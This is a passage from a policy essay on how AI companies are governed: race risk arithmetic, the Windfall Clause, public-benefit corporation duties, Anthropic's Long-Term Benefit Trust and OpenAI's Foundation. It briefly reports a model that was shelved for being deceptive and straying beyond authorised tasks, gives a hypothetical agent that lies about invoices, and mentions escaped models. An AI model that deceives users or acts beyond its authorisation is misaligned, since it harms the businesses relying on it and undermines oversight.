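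Companies can also argue that the risk will exist whoever builds the system. If a less careful rival would otherwise build it with a 0.012% chance of disaster, a company that builds it first with a 0.01% chance prevents 160,000 expected deaths. If the company's entry makes everyone hurry and the chance rises to 0.015%, it causes 240,000 expected deaths. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, and the company has an obvious reason to believe the first. Every developer can also say that its own withdrawal would change nothing. The father with two AI assistants would have survived if either one had been missing, but not if both had, and the same reasoning could imply that no developer is to blame for a dangerous race.

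The strongest reply is that AI may lower other risks. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI medicine prevented 2% of those deaths, it would save 1.2 million lives a year, more than the 800,000 expected deaths from a 0.01% risk of catastrophe. Suppose that waiting a year would halve the risk of catastrophe but delay the medicine by a year. At a risk of 0.01%, waiting would save 400,000 expected lives but lose 1.2 million. At a risk of 1%, it would save 40 million and lose the same 1.2 million. Counting the people who would have been born later would strengthen the case for waiting. Companies might also be able to develop the medicine with narrower, less dangerous systems.

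### The Windfall Clause

A successful AGI project could make its owners extraordinarily rich, and a profit threshold does not by itself require them to share that wealth. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away a significant part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The clause measures profits relative to world economic output.

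For example, a company might promise to pay 1% of annual profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of anything above that. World output is roughly $100 trillion, so the company would pay nothing until its annual profits passed $100 billion. With $2 trillion of profit, it would pay 1% of $900 billion and 20% of $1 trillion, or $209 billion. That is about $26 for everyone on Earth, or a little over $200 for each of the poorest billion people.

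Under a clause like this one, a company would begin to owe something to everyone beyond its investors at $100 billion, the same figure once set for what OpenAI owed its early investors. A company may also be more willing to sign now, while a windfall is unlikely and nobody knows who will get it, than after it has the money.

But profit is a poor measure of how much other people have lost. If competition between AI companies keeps prices low, call-centre workers could lose their jobs without any company earning a windfall. Anthropic would owe nothing because it recently made an operating loss. A company close to the threshold could also reduce its reported profit by buying more chips or paying its staff more.

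The clause does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, since it applies only to a company that has survived and prospered. It would also be hard to enforce, because a company that earned 2% of the world's output could afford to fight any government or charity that tried to collect.

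## Do public-benefit duties bind AI companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors have a legal duty to consider more than profit. This duty is easy to keep when the profitable decision also benefits the public. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". Whether a company then gives up profit depends on what the law requires, who chooses the directors, and who can sue them.

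### What Delaware law asks of directors

Both companies are Delaware corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance three things, without specifying how much weight each should get: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter.

A director who is well informed and has no personal stake in a decision meets the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it. In the earlier example, a company could release a model now, earning $10 billion and doing $4 billion of damage to outsiders, or spend six months making it safer and earn $8 billion. The directors could justify releasing it now by the extra $2 billion, or waiting by the damage avoided. Sensible people could approve of either decision, so a court would probably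 accept either.

The duty therefore allows directors to put the public ahead of profit but rarely forces them to. That permission can still matter. In 2022, Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that refusing the offer would have breached the directors' duties, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a PBC could have taken that worry into account.

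At least every two years, a PBC must also send its stockholders a statement covering the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. But the board picks the standards, so an AI company could choose the number of people with free access to its chatbot, report a rise from 800 million to a billion, and truthfully claim progress without knowing whether the chatbot benefited any of them.

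Delaware law doesn't require companies to use a third-party standard or report publicly, though a company's charter or bylaws can. The model law that many other states have adopted requires companies to report publicly every year against a third-party standard.

Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021, so it has owed its stockholders at least two statements, but it did not have to publish them. Now that anyone can buy its shares, the next statement will be hard to keep private. OpenAI's for-profit business became a PBC in October 2025, and the two-year rule gives it until about October 2027 to produce its first statement.

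### Two million dollars' worth of shares

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the company between them. For a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

Anthropic's stock market listing greatly reduced the stake that shareholders need to sue. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, so the required 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced that trading in its shares began on 19 November and that the offering closed the next day at $83 a share. About 24,100 shares, worth $2 million at that price, are now enough to sue, and a hundred people with $20,000 each could pool their shares to reach that amount.

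Shareholders who sue would have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision. People who own no shares can't sue to enforce the duty, because the PBC statute says that directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI under ordinary law for the damage OpenAI's escaped models did, but not for failing to balance Hugging Face's interests against profit. The statute also doesn't assign any public official to sue on behalf of non-shareholders.

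### How Anthropic divided control

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, defines the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure this benefit. Kreps worried that people inside a "Silicon Valley bubble", convinced their work is good for humanity, might not even ask the right questions.

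Since the law leaves the measure to the board, it matters a great deal who elects the board. Anthropic has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
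| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, has a less secure majority on the company's board than it appears to. According to Ortutay, the Trust elects three of the seven directors on its own, and the general vote, which the founders control, elects another three. The Trust nominates the seventh but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If the trustees and the founders disagreed, each side could have three directors, and the seventh would have the deciding vote.

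The trustees also have no direct say over products. The prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A trustee who thought the next Claude model was dangerous could advise against releasing it or try to replace the directors who supported it. Gadinis noted that the Trust might not be able to remove a majority of them. Even if it could, the model might be released before the new directors met.

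Outside investors have lost some power too. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that holders of preferred shares elected one director before the offering. Now the founders' share decides every seat that the Trust doesn't fill. Outside investors therefore can't force the founders to pursue faster profits, or vote them out if they think the founders have abandoned the mission.

The founders' control can end. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that their special share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The Trust's share never expires, so Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

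The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist. One seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right. Someone who has run health programmes in poor countries is well placed to ask whether AI is benefiting people there, but less so to judge whether a new model will deceive its users.

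### Who can overrule the trustees?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by Anthropic's outside lawyers published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment" and described how a supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

Critics thought stockholders' power over the Trust might make it ineffective. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but called this investor power a "kill switch". When loops read Anthropic's charter in October, it contained no clause letting other shareholders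 override the Trust. Any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees would use their Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described before the filing as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. I expect most people who care about the mission would prefer this to an override by outside investors, because the staff know the models and many joined for the mission.

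 But many of them also own stock, so a long delay to a profitable model would cost them money.

Some kind of override is reasonable because the trustees are unelected and could turn out to be incompetent. But any vote that can remove bad trustees can also remove good ones whose decisions cost the company money. Publishing the trust agreement, along with the trustees' reasons whenever they disagreed with management, would at least let outsiders see which kind had been removed.

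### Anthropic's case for judgement

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the Trust as a way to help directors balance profit and public benefit "at key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which is meant to leave them free to help strike that balance.

This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about leeway. Nobody in 2026 can devise a measure of benefit that will still suit the AI of 2030, and a fixed number in the charter would be subject to Goodhart's law. It may be better to leave hard decisions to disinterested people, like the panel of patients and doctors who weighed missed cancers against false alarms. But that panel worked from figures that anyone could check. Anthropic could keep its flexibility and still let outsiders check its decisions by publishing the trustees' opinions alongside results on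 indicators it had named in advance.

Gadinis thinks a public company's incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as any of these special shares. For example, Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus of 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Companies that mislead investors risk lawsuits and penalties, so such disclosures are more reliable than voluntary reports. However, a company can accurately describe a danger to its investors and still go ahead.

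### The 5% pledge and the suppliers' contracts

Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. This commitment is firmer than the founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth, because the company has already transferred the shares. But the shares carry no general vote, so the fund can pay for good works but has no influence over which models Anthropic releases. If a safety delay cut the share price by 10%, the fund would lose about $7 billion.

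After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, also without general voting rights. But suppliers have other leverage. Zinner notes that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. He adds that these terms don't show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure the company.

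The offering has made it easier for Anthropic to afford restraint. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from it and the private share sale, well above the commitments that fall due within a year, so it could still pay its bills if it had to delay a model for a few months. But it might choose not to delay, particularly if a Chinese competitor had a less cautious model ready. Kreps also expects this pressure.

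### OpenAI's Foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, which gave public officials power over it that they never had over Anthropic. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets on the public's behalf, and OpenAI negotiated its October 2025 restructuring with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation doesn't own a majority of the company, but it alone appoints the directors and can remove them at any time. It announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI.

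Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Rob Bonta, California's, agreed not to oppose the restructuring on several conditions:

- The company's mission must be the same as the Foundation's.
- On questions of safety and security, its directors must consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can demand safeguards and even halt a release.
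- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

The condition on safety is much stricter than Delaware's statute. In the $10 billion release example, OpenAI's directors couldn't defend the decision by pointing to the extra $2 billion if the expected damage came from a safety problem. The conditions also give a role to officials who act for people without shares. The strongest public-benefit obligation on either company therefore comes from OpenAI's history as a charity, so a company that had been a PBC from the start would not have it.

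The obligation doesn't cover decisions about prices, advertising or jobs, which remain subject to the ordinary balancing duty. The conditions also let most of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board, so those directors oversee decisions that they made themselves. The conditions required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who aren't on the company's board, including the chair of the safety committee. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic, the Foundation holds most of its wealth in OpenAI stock. A 10% fall in the value of its original stake would cost it $13 billion that it could have spent on health.

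OpenAI could also try to renegotiate its agreement with the attorneys general. A critic of the company's structure told Fortune that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation. This is only a prediction, but it suggests that the conditions would become expensive when OpenAI tried to go public.

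### Musk's lawsuit

The most prominent attempt to enforce OpenAI's mission in court was Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, argued that Altman and others had betrayed a charity for private gain. OpenAI replied that Musk, who by then owned a competing AI company, wanted to hold OpenAI back.

Musk's suit against OpenAI failed in May 2026 because he had brought it too late. The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so the outcome doesn't show whether the company kept its promises.

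The case does show why a mission is hard to enforce in practice. A company usually drifts from its purpose through many small decisions, none of which is an obvious reason to sue. By the time the pattern is clear, the deadline for challenging the early decisions may have passed. Few people who might object have Musk's money, and even fewer were founding donors. An attorney general doesn't need either, but does need the staff and political will to challenge one of the richest companies in the country.

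### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI has given up at least one planned release for reasons other than sales. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had intended to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

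This looks like progress since the GPT-4o update, when good results with users outweighed testers' unease. In 2026 the bad test results won.

But a deceptive model is also a bad product. A company that lets an AI agent handle its invoices doesn't want it to lie about which ones it has paid or start reorganising the customer database. If GPT-6.1 Astra had done something like that, OpenAI could have lost contracts worth far more than a month of sales, so a purely commercial company might have shelved the model too.

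A hypothetical example shows when the two explanations predict different decisions. Suppose releasing a model now would earn an extra $1 billion but carries a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $10 billion and other people $20 billion. The developer's own expected loss is $500 million, so a company that cares only about profit should release the model. The expected loss to everyone, including the developer, is $1.5 billion, which is more than the gain, so waiting is better for the public. If the chance of an accident is 15%, the developer's own expected loss rises to $1.5 billion, and even a company that cares only about profit should wait.

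Shelving the model is evidence of a non-commercial standard only if OpenAI's situation was more like the first case. Outsiders don't know what the company expected to lose by releasing it or by shelving it. Jain's explanation is some evidence of such a standard, since it was about alignment standards and not customers. But the company set those standards itself and can change them.

The decision may also have cost OpenAI little. In November, within weeks of declining to sell the model that fell short, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. Withholding the earlier model was worthwhile, but a harder test would be withholding one that customers loved and that mainly endangered other people.

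### Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's has already been through that kind of conflict. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the agreement set up an independent board to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The arrangement worked fairly well for years, and Ben & Jerry's took political positions that few subsidiaries of a large company would have risked.

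In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories because its board considered sales there inconsistent with the company's values. Its parent company, Unilever, then faced boycotts, and some American states sold their investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli side of the business to the local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream in the territories. The board sued Unilever, failed to get an emergency order blocking the sale, and later settled.

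The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing it over Gaza, which Unilever denied. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying the company had lost its independence. That December its new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, introduced term limits for the independent board that would force out its long-serving chair.

The independent board of Ben & Jerry's had authority over the mission, but Unilever owned the business and could sell part of it. Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Foundation are in a stronger position because they elect directors of the company itself. If the Ben & Jerry's board could have replaced Unilever's directors, the sale in Israel might never have happened. But Anthropic's trustees can replace only three of seven directors without anyone else's consent, and as at Ben & Jerry's, the people running the business might act before the trustees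 could.
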